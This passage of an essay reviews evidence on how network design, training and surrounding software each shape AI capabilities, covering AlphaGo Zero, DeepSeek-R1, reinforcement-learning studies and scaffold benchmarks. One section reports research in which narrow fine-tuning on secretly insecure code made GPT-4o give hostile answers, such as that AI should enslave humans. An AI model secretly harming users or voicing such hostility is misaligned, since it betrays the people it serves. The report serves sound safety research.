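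Both replies rebut a bad inference, but neither shows that a model reasons. The reply from Grzankowski and colleagues relies on what users get out of a model, which leaves open how the model produces it. The slogan also omits post-training, which often rewards whole answers.

The training objective does affect how a model behaves, and the best evidence comes from Tom McCoy and colleagues. In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), they reasoned that a system trained to predict text should do better when the right answer is itself a likely piece of text, even on tasks where likelihood shouldn't matter. They tested GPT-4 on a cipher that shifts every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. It decoded 51% of the messages correctly when the answer was a probable sentence and 13% when it was an improbable one, although the procedure is the same. In a 2024 follow-up, they tested OpenAI's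 o1, an early reasoning model. It did much better overall, especially on unusual versions of familiar tasks, but it was still more accurate when the answer was probable, and it used fewer tokens to reach those answers.

This result is more useful than the slogan because it predicts where a model will make mistakes. It also shows that later training can greatly reduce the effect without removing it. GPT-4 and o1 are old models, so their percentages may not hold for current ones.

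### The mathematics of autumn 2026

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an internal model. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and sorted the results into 372 groups. Dent's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (2026) reports that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took about as much computation as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. It also links to versions of many of the proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step.

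In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's models to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed. Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture about which quantities a small number of additions and multiplications can compute.

The new proofs don't contradict the TC⁰ theorem, because the theorem covers a single pass and the model thought for three hours. One of the proofs, of VP ≠ VNP, concerns the permanent, a number calculated from a square table of other numbers. Merrill and Sabharwal had listed the permanent among the things that a transformer can't compute in a single pass, given another standard assumption. Aaronson (2026) explains in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that the new proofs establish that arithmetic circuits can't compute it efficiently either.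 A model can prove that the calculation is hard without calculating the permanent of a huge table. The proofs do weaken the looser claim that people used to draw from the theorem, that models with a fixed depth can't carry out long, deep reasoning.

LeCun's formula does worse, at least as a forecast about systems. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, gives the length of the Riemann proof as 17.4 million lines of Lean. If each line had an independent chance of error and no error could be repaired, even odds of success would require fewer than one error in 25 million lines. Claude doesn't need to be that accurate, because Lean rejects faulty steps and someone or something then fixes them. The proof is good evidence that checked work can get very long, but poor evidence about how often a model catches its own mistakes without help. Aaronson,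 a complexity theorist, also observed on 20 November that mathematicians had not had to retract any AI result with a Lean certificate, though several without one had failed. As LeCun would expect, errors survive more often where nothing checks for them.

As for predicting the next word, some of the October proofs contain ideas that were in no earlier text. One concerns how many colors it takes to paint the whole plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart have the same color. Mathematicians knew that at least five were necessary, because there is a large network of points that can't be colored with four. OpenAI's model proved that five aren't enough. It showed that any coloring with five colors would imply the existence of a better-behaved one, and then that no such better-behaved coloring exists. Related colorings were already in the literature, but this use of them was new. Gasarch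 (2026), in *Conjectures that I thought would not be proved in my lifetime....were*, writes that the proof did not come from a clever computer search for a bigger network, which would have been the natural guess.

The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had a similar reaction to the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a statement about how hard it is even to approximate the best solution to many problems. Moshkovitz had worked towards a proof for years. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) quotes messages in which Moshkovitz complains that the paper is almost unreadable without AI help and says that it introduces "a completely new bizarre code". The system that produced this was doing more than repeating familiar phrases. But it had presumably also gone through a lot of post-training, so the proofs don't show how far next-word prediction alone would have got.

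### Does the success belong to the model or to the system?

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, argues for neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with symbolic software such as planners and proof checkers. He had already made the case in *AlphaProof, AlphaGeometry, ChatGPT, and why the future of AI is neurosymbolic* (2024). On this view, the 2026 proofs are successes for hybrid systems, and language models by themselves remain as limited as critics thought.

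Experiments support hybrids of neural networks and symbolic tools. Marcus's *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI* reports that a network joined to a symbolic planner solved the three-block Tower of Hanoi puzzle 95% of the time, against 34% for the best network without one. The clearest case in mathematics is *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2026), which used language models to write proofs in Lean because the models' unreliability limits their use in research. Its best agent solved 9 of 353 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The credit plainly goes to the combination of language model and proof checker, and a fairly simple combination was enough, since a basic loop that alternated between writing and checking solved the same nine problems, though at a higher cost on the hardest ones.

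The Riemann proof also fits Marcus's account. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, Marcus (2026) stresses that Alpöge guided the work for months and that it relied on Lean and on mathlib, a library of more than two million lines of formalized mathematics that many people had built over years. Crediting the proof to "the model" leaves out most of the system, including an exceptional mathematician.

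The October results are harder to fit into this account. In *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop*, published the day after the release, Marcus (2026) objected that OpenAI had disclosed neither the architecture nor the procedure, and that the results might be just "a clever leveraging of Lean" and of artificial training data. The complaint about disclosure was fair, though the number of attempted problems gives some idea of the failure rate. The use of a single prompt rules out months of human guidance. But the word "agent" implies some scaffold, and whether the model could call Lean while it searched for a proof affects who or what deserves the credit.

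OpenAI's October announcement links its model to the one behind an earlier result, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), which solved a famous question about whether the equations of fluid motion can break down. According to OpenAI's timeline, quoted in Willison's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), a group of agents reached the solution after about 88 hours, and a different model, GPT-6 Astra, spent another 17 hours putting it into Lean and checking it. So Lean seems to have confirmed a proof that already existed, though the agents may have had other tools, and Lean may have supplied rewards during training. The run's independence is also disputed. Tristan Buckmaster, who had been working on related problems with Alpöge, asked OpenAI whether it had trained the model on their Codex sessions, and says he got no answer about training.

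*A Beginner's Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean* (Liehr, Muñoz-Lahoz and Taylor) explains that a Lean certificate establishes that a conclusion follows from its assumptions. Lean can reject a bad proof of the coloring theorem, but it doesn't suggest the better-behaved coloring. In these systems, most of the ideas come from the language model. Marcus is right that the proofs don't show what a bare model can do, but that is a much weaker claim than the original arguments, which were meant to show that building on language models would lead nowhere.

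Marcus's stronger point is about fields outside mathematics. A computer can check a proof with little computation and near certainty, so mathematics is unusually well suited both to reinforcement learning and to catching errors during a run. Medicine and business have nothing like Lean. In the formula above, r may be close to 1 for a formal proof and far lower for a diagnosis, even with the same weights. Neither proofs about transformers nor more theorems proved by the same models can show how far the mathematical ability carries over to other fields. Within mathematics, the most direct way to test how much of the success is due to the tools would be to give the October model the same 4,000 problems twice, once with its tools and once without.

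## Experiments that change only the architecture or only the training

The most direct way to learn how much an AI's network design, training and software each contribute to what it can do is to change one and hold the others fixed. DeepMind varied all three in 2017 with AlphaGo Zero, its program for the board game Go. Few later studies have been as thorough, although researchers have since run good experiments that vary one of the three at a time in language models.

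### AlphaGo Zero: network, training and search

AlphaGo Zero consists of a neural network and a search program. The network takes a board position and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. The search program simulates possible continuations, 1,600 per move during training. It favors moves the network rates highly and moves it has rarely tried, and it uses the network to evaluate each new position. It then plays the move it examined most often.

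The network started with random weights and learned from games the program played against itself. Training adjusted the weights so that the network better predicted which moves the search would select and who would win. As the network improved, the search became stronger and produced better moves for the network to learn from.

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, reports playing strength in Elo points. A 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games.

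| What changed | What stayed the same | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A plain convolutional network became a residual one, which has shortcuts around groups of layers | Training games, training objective, search | Gain of more than 600 Elo |
| Two networks, one for moves and one for evaluating positions, became one | Training games, training objective, search | Gain of about 600 Elo |
| Self-play replaced human expert games in training | Architecture | The self-taught player was ahead within 24 hours |
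| Training dropped human games, and the program dropped handcrafted inputs and an older way of evaluating positions | Architecture and reinforcement learning method | 4,858 Elo (AlphaGo Master) against 5,185 (AlphaGo Zero) |
| The program played with search instead of without it | Trained weights | 3,055 Elo without search, 5,185 with it |

The first two rows isolate the effect of the architecture, because every network learned from the same fixed set of games. But part of the gain from merging the two networks came from searching more positions. One network needs less computation than two, so the program could examine more positions in its five seconds per move.

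The comparison with the network trained on human games changes only the training. That network predicted professionals' moves better than the self-taught one but lost to it, so a test of how well a network imitates experts would have ranked the two players in the wrong order. AlphaGo Master's rating is a less reliable guide to the value of self-play, because Master differed from AlphaGo Zero in more than its use of human games.

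Search made the largest difference, 2,130 points with identical weights. That figure measures how much the finished program depends on search when it plays, not how much search contributed overall, because the network without search had also learned from moves that the search selected. For the same reason, adding up the gains in the table wouldn't show what percentage of AlphaGo Zero's ability came from each layer.

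### LSTMs against transformers

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, compared transformers with LSTMs, an older design that reads text step by step. They trained small versions of each, with 1.6 million to 29 million weights, and tuned the learning rate the same way for both. Then they measured how much computation each design needed to reach a given loss, the average penalty for poor predictions.

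The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times as much to reach a stricter target of 4.4. (The paper gives these targets as 3.4 and 2.5 because it subtracts 1.9, the part of the loss that no model can remove.) Both targets are easy by current standards. A model would get a loss of 5.3 by guessing among 200 equally likely tokens, and 4.4 by guessing among about 80.

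The gap widens because the two designs improve at different rates. For each one, Gundlach and colleagues fitted a curve of the form

loss − 1.9 = a / Cᵇ

where C is the training compute, and a and b are constants. If two designs differed only in a, one would always need the same multiple of the other's computation. But the transformer also has a larger b, so its advantage grows as the target gets stricter. By extrapolating the curves, they estimate an advantage of about 77 times at the compute levels of 2017. For 2023, they put the switch from LSTMs to early transformers at 352 times.

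A small experiment can therefore find the better architecture and still greatly underestimate its value. It could even make the worse one look better, if the better one's advantage appears only at a larger scale. Most later changes to the transformer seem safer to test on small models. When the team removed several improvements made since 2017, the model needed more computation, but b barely changed. Gains also overlap, so multiplying the individual improvements together predicted that the modern transformer would be 21.7 times as efficient as the LSTM, while the measured figure was 7.9.

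These experiments don't isolate attention perfectly, because the modern transformer also had newer components and a different learning-rate schedule. Researchers have also tuned large transformers much more than large LSTMs, so better LSTM settings might narrow the gap. The figures for 2017 and 2023 are much less certain than the measured ones. The study is good evidence that architecture strongly affects how much compute it takes to reach a given loss, but it doesn't identify anything an LSTM could never learn.

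### Hybrid and diffusion models

An LSTM compresses all earlier text into a memory of fixed size. A transformer keeps the keys and values of every earlier token, so it can look up an exact name from many pages back, but its memory use grows with the length of the text. Hybrid models use one approach in some layers and the other in the rest.

In *Kimi Linear* (2025), the Chinese company Moonshot AI trained a hybrid model and a full-attention model with the same recipe on the same 1.4 trillion tokens. Three of every four attention layers in the hybrid used a recurrent method with a fixed-size memory. The hybrid scored higher on both short and long texts, needed up to 75% less memory for keys and values, and generated text up to six times as fast with a context of a million tokens. This suggests that a good language model needs full attention in only some of its layers, though an independent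 replication would be useful because Moonshot designed the hybrid.

Diffusion language models start with masked tokens and fill them in over several rounds, instead of writing from left to right. In *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025), Prabhudesai and colleagues trained diffusion models and ordinary language models on the same limited text. The ordinary models did better when computation was scarce, but the diffusion models overtook them when there was enough computation for many passes through the text. This is probably because each pass masks different tokens, so the model has new predictions to learn from the same sentence.

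The diffusion models in this study were transformers too, although people often describe diffusion as a rival architecture. The study changed the training task and which tokens attention could use. A company with plenty of fresh text and a fixed computing budget has less reason to switch to diffusion than one that is running out of text.

### DeepSeek-R1 before and after reinforcement learning

The Chinese company DeepSeek ran an experiment that changed only the training. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the company applied reinforcement learning to a pretrained model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, without first fine-tuning it on worked examples of reasoning. The resulting model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, has the same architecture as the base model but different weights.

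For each question, the model wrote 16 answers. Software gave a reward for a correct final answer or working code, and another for putting the reasoning and the answer in the required format. The training method, called GRPO, then compared each answer with the rest of its group:

advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If 4 of the 16 answers are correct and the format reward is the same for all, each correct answer gets an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all 16 are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

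DeepSeek tracked progress on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for strong American high school students.

| What DeepSeek tested | Correct answers | What produced the change |
|---|---|---|
| The model before reinforcement learning | 15.6% | |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero, one answer per question | 77.9% | Training |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero, most common of several answers | 86.7% | The system around the model |

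The gain of 62 points came from training. The last 9 came from software that collected several answers and took a majority vote, with no change to the weights. Training also led the model to write much longer chains of thought, so the 62 points partly reflect extra computation at run time. But extra computation achieves much less without this training. OpenAI's GPT-4o rose only from 9.3% to 13.4% on the same exam with a majority vote over 64 answers.

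The base model also mattered. In early attempts with smaller models of 7 billion and 16 billion weights, answers got longer and more repetitive without getting more accurate. DeepSeek acknowledges that the pretraining data included many web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models, so the base model may already have been trained on a good deal of step-by-step reasoning. To check whether this explained the gains, DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning to Qwen2-Math-7B, which predates OpenAI's first reasoning model. That version scored 22.3%, against 7.9% for the standard instruction-tuned one. Reinforcement learning can therefore help without such data, though the gain was far smaller.

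DeepSeek-R1 went through more training stages than R1-Zero, including training on conversational examples, partly because R1-Zero's output mixed languages and was hard to read. DeepSeek also released smaller "distilled" models, which it made by training existing Qwen and Llama models to imitate 800,000 examples generated with R1, without applying reinforcement learning to them. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B therefore has Llama's architecture, and the "R1" in its name refers to the source of its training data. Someone who downloads a small "R1" to run on a laptop gets one of these distilled models, not the 671-billion-parameter original. On GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, the smallest distilled model scored 33.8%, compared with 71.5% for R1.

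The distilled models also allow a comparison of two kinds of training on the same base design. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 47.0% on the AIME after more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, while one of the same size trained to imitate R1's answers scored 72.6%. For smaller models, imitating a strong teacher took less compute and worked better, but it required training the teacher first.

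### Post-training against scaffold work on GPT-4

In 2024 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared the effects of training and scaffold changes by testing agents built on different versions of GPT-4. The 195 tasks included setting up a web server and answering research questions. With nearly the same simple scaffold, the pretrained model completed about 5% of the tasks and OpenAI's June 2023 version completed about 30%. METR put the gain from post-training at 26 percentage points, roughly the same as the gain from replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in its best agent.

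METR then spent considerable effort on better prompts, more tools and a second model that picked the best of eight possible actions. The success rate rose by another 8 points, which wasn't statistically significant. METR had spent only a day or two adapting its prompts to the pretrained model, so the 26-point gain may overstate the effect of post-training. Models and scaffolds have changed so much since then that newer experiments are a better guide to what a scaffold adds today.

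### Does reinforcement learning add ability or draw it out?

DeepSeek's results don't show whether R1-Zero learned to solve new kinds of problems or became more reliable at problems the base model could already solve occasionally. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tried to distinguish these possibilities by giving models many attempts at each problem.

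Their measure, pass@k, is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model has a probability p of solving a problem each time, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A problem that the model solves 1% of the time contributes 0.01 to pass@1 but 0.92 to pass@256. Suppose a base model has a 10% chance of solving each of two problems, and training raises its chance on one to 90% but lowers its chance on the other to zero. Pass@1 rises from 10% to 45%, but pass@256 falls from nearly 100% to 50%.

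Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems with images, mostly using Qwen models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics test, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. The base models could also solve almost all the problems that the trained models could. Distillation, by contrast, raised the score at every number of attempts. Yue and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning as then practiced made models more efficient at finding answers they could already reach, whereas a stronger teacher could give them new ways of reasoning.

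One objection is that a base model might reach correct answers by luck. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) therefore proposes a stricter measure, CoT-Pass@K, which takes the correctness of the reasoning into account. This is sensible, but lucky guesses probably don't explain the whole result. Yue and colleagues manually checked the answers to the hardest solvable problems in one test. They found at least one sound chain of thought for 24 of the 25 problems the base model solved and 23 of the 25 the trained model solved. The pattern was similar in programming tasks, where a guess is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests.

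*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) accepts that pass@256 usually falls but disputes what this means. In a typical set-up, the model makes eight attempts at each training problem. If even one succeeds, the model's chance of success per attempt is probably around one in eight, which makes its chance of at least one success in 256 attempts almost 100%. More training on that problem can hardly raise pass@256, but it can make the model's answers less varied, which lowers the score on other problems.

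In one experiment with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, training from the 5th to the 20th pass through the data raised pass@1 only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. The trained model solved some problems that the base model had failed 256 times, but it failed a larger number that the base model had solved. Training only on problems with no success in eight attempts raised pass@256 above the base model's on difficult tests. The set-up penalizes wrong answers, so the model can learn something even from eight failures. This result is stronger evidence that training can make new problems solvable than the newly solved problems in the first run are. A model with a 0.1% chance of solving a problem will fail all 256 attempts 77% of the time, so some problems that look unsolvable will turn out to be solvable without any training.

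Nobody outside the companies knows exactly what most base models learned in pretraining, so the most informative reply is a controlled experiment. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, trained small models from scratch on artificial arithmetic stories. (This Yue is not the lead author of the earlier paper.) The pretraining data contained only problems that took 2 to 10 operations. The team then applied reinforcement learning on problems of different difficulty and counted an answer as correct only if every step was right.

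On problems like those in pretraining, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but not pass@128, as Yue and colleagues would predict. Training on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model could solve only sometimes, raised pass@128 on those problems and on harder ones. The gains disappeared when the training problems were too easy or too hard. Reinforcement learning also transferred to a new type of story only if the model had seen enough of it in pretraining. A 1% share of the pretraining data was enough, but 0.1% or less was not. These models have only 100 million weights and were trained only on arithmetic stories, so the thresholds may not carry over to large models. Still, the experiment explains well why earlier studies disagreed.

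Studies of other training methods fit this explanation to varying degrees. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) argues that training narrows a model's range at first but can widen it if training continues long enough. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) raised both pass@1 and pass@256 by giving models a teacher's help on problems at the edge of their ability. The method succeeded in practice, but the result is weak evidence against Yue and colleagues, who already held that a teacher can add ability.

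Agents may gain more from reinforcement learning than models that answer in one go. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) used questions that require two dependent searches, such as finding the director of a film and then the director's nationality. With 64 attempts per question, the base model solved 77 of 100 and the version trained by reinforcement learning solved 81, gaining five questions and losing one. The paper treats this as a real expansion, but a gain of five isn't far above the noise, since the same training led the model to gain three and lose three mathematics problems of a kind it hadn't practiced. The comparison with imitation is more convincing. A model that learned from expert examples on the same 200 training problems solved only 73 questions. The version trained by reinforcement learning solved nine questions that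 the imitation model missed, and missed only one that the imitation model solved.

The dispute has continued into late 2026. *What Broke & Why* (2026) calls its result "decisive" evidence that reinforcement learning only sharpens existing ability. Its trained Qwen3-14B model gained 2.1 points at pass@1 but fell from 0.667 to 0.633 at pass@64. Solving 20 and then 19 of 30 problems would give those pass@64 scores, so the drop may reflect a single problem. A survey from February, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), gives a better summary, which is that the effect depends on how close the base model already is to solving the task.

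Reliability and new ability are also harder to tell apart on long tasks. Suppose a task has ten steps and a base model gets each one right 1% of the time. Its chance of finishing is one in 10²⁰, so it would fail in any realistic number of attempts. If training raises each step to 80%, the model finishes about 11% of the time. For anyone using the model or worried about its misuse, that is a new ability, even if training only made the model more reliable at steps it could already do.

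AlphaGo Zero started from random weights, which shows that reinforcement learning can do more than draw out abilities a model already has. But it learned from a search that kept finding better moves than the network would have picked by itself. In the method DeepSeek used, the model learns only from its own attempts, so a good starting point matters much more. The experiments above mostly used models that were small or old by the standards of late 2026, and they don't show what much longer training does to the largest models.

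### Narrow training that changed behavior broadly

Training can also change how safely a model behaves while its architecture stays the same. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples in which a user asks for coding help and the assistant supplies insecure code without saying so. The examples contained nothing about politics, ethics or AI.

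The team then asked the model open questions unrelated to programming. On a selected set of questions, it gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, including claims that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers to the same questions. The team had chosen questions that brought out the effect, so the 20% is not an estimate for ordinary conversations.

Two control experiments help identify the cause. A model trained on secure code didn't become hostile, so fine-tuning on code wasn't enough. A model trained on similarly insecure code that users had requested for a computer security class didn't become hostile either. In that training data the assistant was doing what the user wanted, whereas in the original data it was secretly harming the user. The most likely explanation is that the original training strengthened a general tendency to act against people.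 The effect was weaker in an open model trained the same way, so the starting model matters too.

A safety test of the original model is therefore weak evidence about the risks of a fine-tuned version, even if the new data look narrow and both run in the same product. This fine-tuning, like the removal of Llama 3's safety training, would fall far below the European Commission's one-third threshold for modified models.

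### Models whose designs are secret

These methods are hard to apply to the leading commercial models because outsiders can't change only the architecture or only the training. They rarely have access to the version before post-training, and they don't know the architecture or the training data. METR left GPT-4 Turbo out of its GPT-4 comparison because the model probably had a different base, so METR couldn't have attributed a difference in scores to post-training. The same difficulty applies to almost any claim about why a new model is better.

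Experiments on open models only partly fill the gap. They can show that an effect exists, such as broad misbehavior after narrow training, and they can test explanations for it. They can't reliably show how large the effect would be in a secret model that is much larger and was trained differently. Even within the single set of small experiments in the LSTM comparison, the advantage more than tripled between two loss targets.

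DeepSeek did more than most companies by publishing scores for several stages of R1's training. Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models* reports that it also let outside scientists examine its models for publication in Nature, which is rare for an AI company. Other developers could publish similar comparisons without revealing their designs. Scores before and after post-training, each with and without tools, would be enough to show how much of a new model's improvement came from post-training and how much came from tools.

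## Experiments that change only the software around the model

Outsiders can't retrain a closed model or change its design, but they can run it in different scaffolds. This makes the scaffold the easiest layer to test by itself, and researchers published many such tests in 2026. In some tests, switching scaffolds changed a model's score by more than 25 points, while in others it changed little except the cost.

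*MedicalHarness* (2026) divides the variation in agents' scores into four parts: the model, the scaffold, the interaction between them, and differences between repeated runs of the same set-up. The model and scaffold interact when a scaffold helps one model more than another. Repeated runs differ because one randomly drawn token early on can lead an agent to try a different solution. Much of the disagreement between the studies arises because some separate these four parts better than others.

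### Tests that found large effects

Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, published the hypotheses and the planned analysis before collecting any data. This practice, called pre-registration, makes it harder to pick out a flattering result afterwards. The test used 139 questions from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants whose questions require web searches, reading files and several steps of reasoning. Five models attempted every question three times in each of three scaffolds:

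- ReAct is a plain loop in which the model acts, reads the result and acts again.
- Planner-Actor-Rater uses the same model in three roles, to plan, to act, and to check the answer and send it back if necessary.
- Planner-then-executor has the model write a complete plan, which a fresh prompt then tells it to carry out.

These are the scores on the 86 harder questions, with crashed runs counted as failures.

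| Model | ReAct | Planner-Actor-Rater | Planner-then-executor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.4% | 42.6% | 22.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.3% | 62.0% | 59.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.8% | 69.8% | 65.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.4% | 75.2% | 86.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.4% | 77.9% | 82.2% |

Starace reports a headline gap of 28 points for Opus, from 56% to 84%. That figure excludes runs that failed because of a fault in handling an error code from Anthropic's servers. The gap is 14 points if those runs count as failures. ReAct also had a web browser instead of a search tool, and it had no text editor, so neither figure isolates the effect of how the scaffold organizes the work.

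The other two scaffolds had identical tools, so comparing them is fairer. With the faulty runs excluded, Opus's scores with the two scaffolds differed by only 1 point. Haiku scored 26 points higher with Planner-Actor-Rater, while Gemini scored 11 points higher with planner-then-executor. Even in the cleanest comparison, then, the choice of scaffold can have a large effect on scores, but which scaffold does better depends on the model.

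Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on their scaffolds. Among the Claude models, this held on the easier questions but not on the harder ones, where Opus had the widest gap. However, all the models ran with reasoning modes switched off, so a separate planning step may have replaced some of the thinking they would normally do before answering. The gaps could be smaller in ordinary use.

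*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026) covers more kinds of work. It reports 21,730 runs of nine models on nine benchmarks, which cost about $40,000. Fair comparisons had been rare until then, with four or more of the listed models tested in the same scaffold on only two of the nine benchmarks. The team mostly used scaffolds designed for particular benchmarks, and also ran its own generalist scaffold on three benchmarks.

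The choice of scaffold can greatly change how many problems a model solves. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites the leaderboard's results on a set of 50 software bugs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 fixed 68% of them in SWE-Agent, a specialist scaffold for repairing code, but 34% in the generalist one. GPT-5 fixed 46% in SWE-Agent and 12% in the generalist scaffold.

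Gundlach, Brown and colleagues used the leaderboard's data to estimate whether models or scaffolds account for more of the variation in scores. They first predicted each score from the benchmark and the cost of the run, which explained about 52% of the variation. Adding the identity of the scaffold improved the prediction more than adding the identity of the model.

Controlling for cost is reasonable for a buyer with a fixed budget. In the strongest cases, changing the scaffold gave the same accuracy for about a hundredth of the price. But cost depends partly on the model. When Kapoor and colleagues ran their tests, Claude Opus 4.1 cost 150 times as much per input token as Gemini 2.0 Flash. If a model scores higher and costs more, controlling for cost attributes part of its advantage to cost. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) analyzed a larger set of runs from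 the leaderboard without controlling for cost and found about even odds that models varied more than scaffolds.

### Tests that found small effects

The leaderboard compares specialist scaffolds with a generalist one. Developers are more likely to choose between finished products, and the differences between those are much smaller.

METR mostly tests models in its own simple scaffolds, and critics suspected that this understated what the models could do in a commercial coding agent. In February 2026 it compared the two. Its measure is the time horizon, which expresses a model's ability as a length of task. METR records or estimates how long each task takes a skilled person, runs the model on the same tasks, and fits a curve of the form

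chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

Here t is the time the task takes a person, h is the time horizon, and b determines how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is 50%. If h were two hours and b were 1, the model would complete 67% of one-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks. A two-hour time horizon therefore describes how difficult the tasks are, not how long the model can keep running.

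METR ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and in ReAct. It ran GPT-5 in Codex and in Triframe, a METR scaffold that generates several possible actions at each step and carries out the one the model rates highest. To allow for chance, METR recalculated the time horizons on many random resamples of the results. Claude Code gave a longer time horizon than ReAct in 50.7% of the resamples, and Codex gave a longer one than Triframe in only 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant.

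The commercial scaffolds were at a disadvantage because their makers designed them for a person who checks in on the work. GPT-5 in Codex often ended by offering to do more, though there was no user to reply. METR also ran Codex with the general GPT-5 instead of GPT-5-Codex, which might suit it better. METR doubted that GPT-5-Codex would more than double the time horizon, but a smaller gain could still be substantial. Token limits were probably not the problem, since Claude Code's result barely changed when METR quadrupled its token budget.

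*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) compared three open-source scaffolds (Goose, OpenCode and OpenHands) with two models on 50 command-line tasks. With the same model, success rates differed between scaffolds by 0 to 8 percentage points. The largest gap, 38% versus 46%, had a 95% interval of 0 to 18 points. But OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens as Goose per task solved.

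That ratio is probably too high. With the Qwen model, Goose's reported total averages about 750 tokens per turn, compared with about 26,000 for OpenCode. But 750 tokens would hardly cover the instructions, let alone the history that coding agents normally resend at every turn. Goose may not count the repeated text. Vats and Golev acknowledge that differences in how the scaffolds count tokens may explain part of the gap.

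### Comparing a change of scaffold with a rerun

These studies don't measure how much a score varies when the same setup is run again. Liu and Han measured this in *What Does a Harness Buy?* (October 2026). They ran seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, then repeated many of the runs with the same settings. The main benchmark was SWE-bench Verified, in which an agent repairs real bugs in public software projects. Liu and Han divided it into the 45 hardest tasks and 447 others, of which they could score 445.

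On the hard tasks, they counted how often a task passed in one run and failed in the other.

| What changed between two runs | Tasks with a different outcome (median) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 13% |
| The scaffold | 13% |
| The model | 26% |

In a typical comparison, switching scaffolds changed no more task outcomes than rerunning the same one. The agents also edited much the same files whether the scaffold was switched or rerun. When only one scaffold passed a task in the first run, it was no more likely than chance to be the only one to pass it in the second.

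On the larger set of tasks, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by 0.2 points on average across four models, even though Claude Code begins each request with about 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool definitions and mini-SWE-agent with about 800. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 36, 37 and 36 of the 45 hard tasks in Claude Code, 37 in mini-SWE-agent and 38 in OpenCode.

Reruns also expose false discoveries. In its first run on the 445 tasks, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's scores in the three scaffolds were within 0.2 points of one another. In the second run, mini-SWE-agent was 3.4 points behind OpenCode, a statistically significant difference that someone who had made only that run could have published as an effect of the scaffold. Over both runs the gap was 1.8 points, which is not significant.

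Small tests also miss real effects. Liu and Han calculate that a comparison on 45 tasks would detect a true difference of 13 points only about half the time. With 445 tasks, it would detect a difference of about 5 points four times in five. Their results therefore rule out large general advantages for any of the three scaffolds, but not an advantage of 2 or 3 points with a particular model.

They did find one fairly clear effect on the larger set. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points below the other two, apparently because of a limit on the length of a single response. When the model reached the limit, Claude Code prompted it to continue, but OpenCode did not. Reaching the limit ended 34 of OpenCode's attempts, 33 of which failed. Raising the limit increased OpenCode's successes on the affected tasks from 86 to 99 out of 146 attempts, which fits this explanation, although the increase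 was not statistically significant.

### A worked example of interaction

The choice of scaffold changed which of two models looked better on the set of 45 hard tasks. Each model attempted every task twice in each scaffold.

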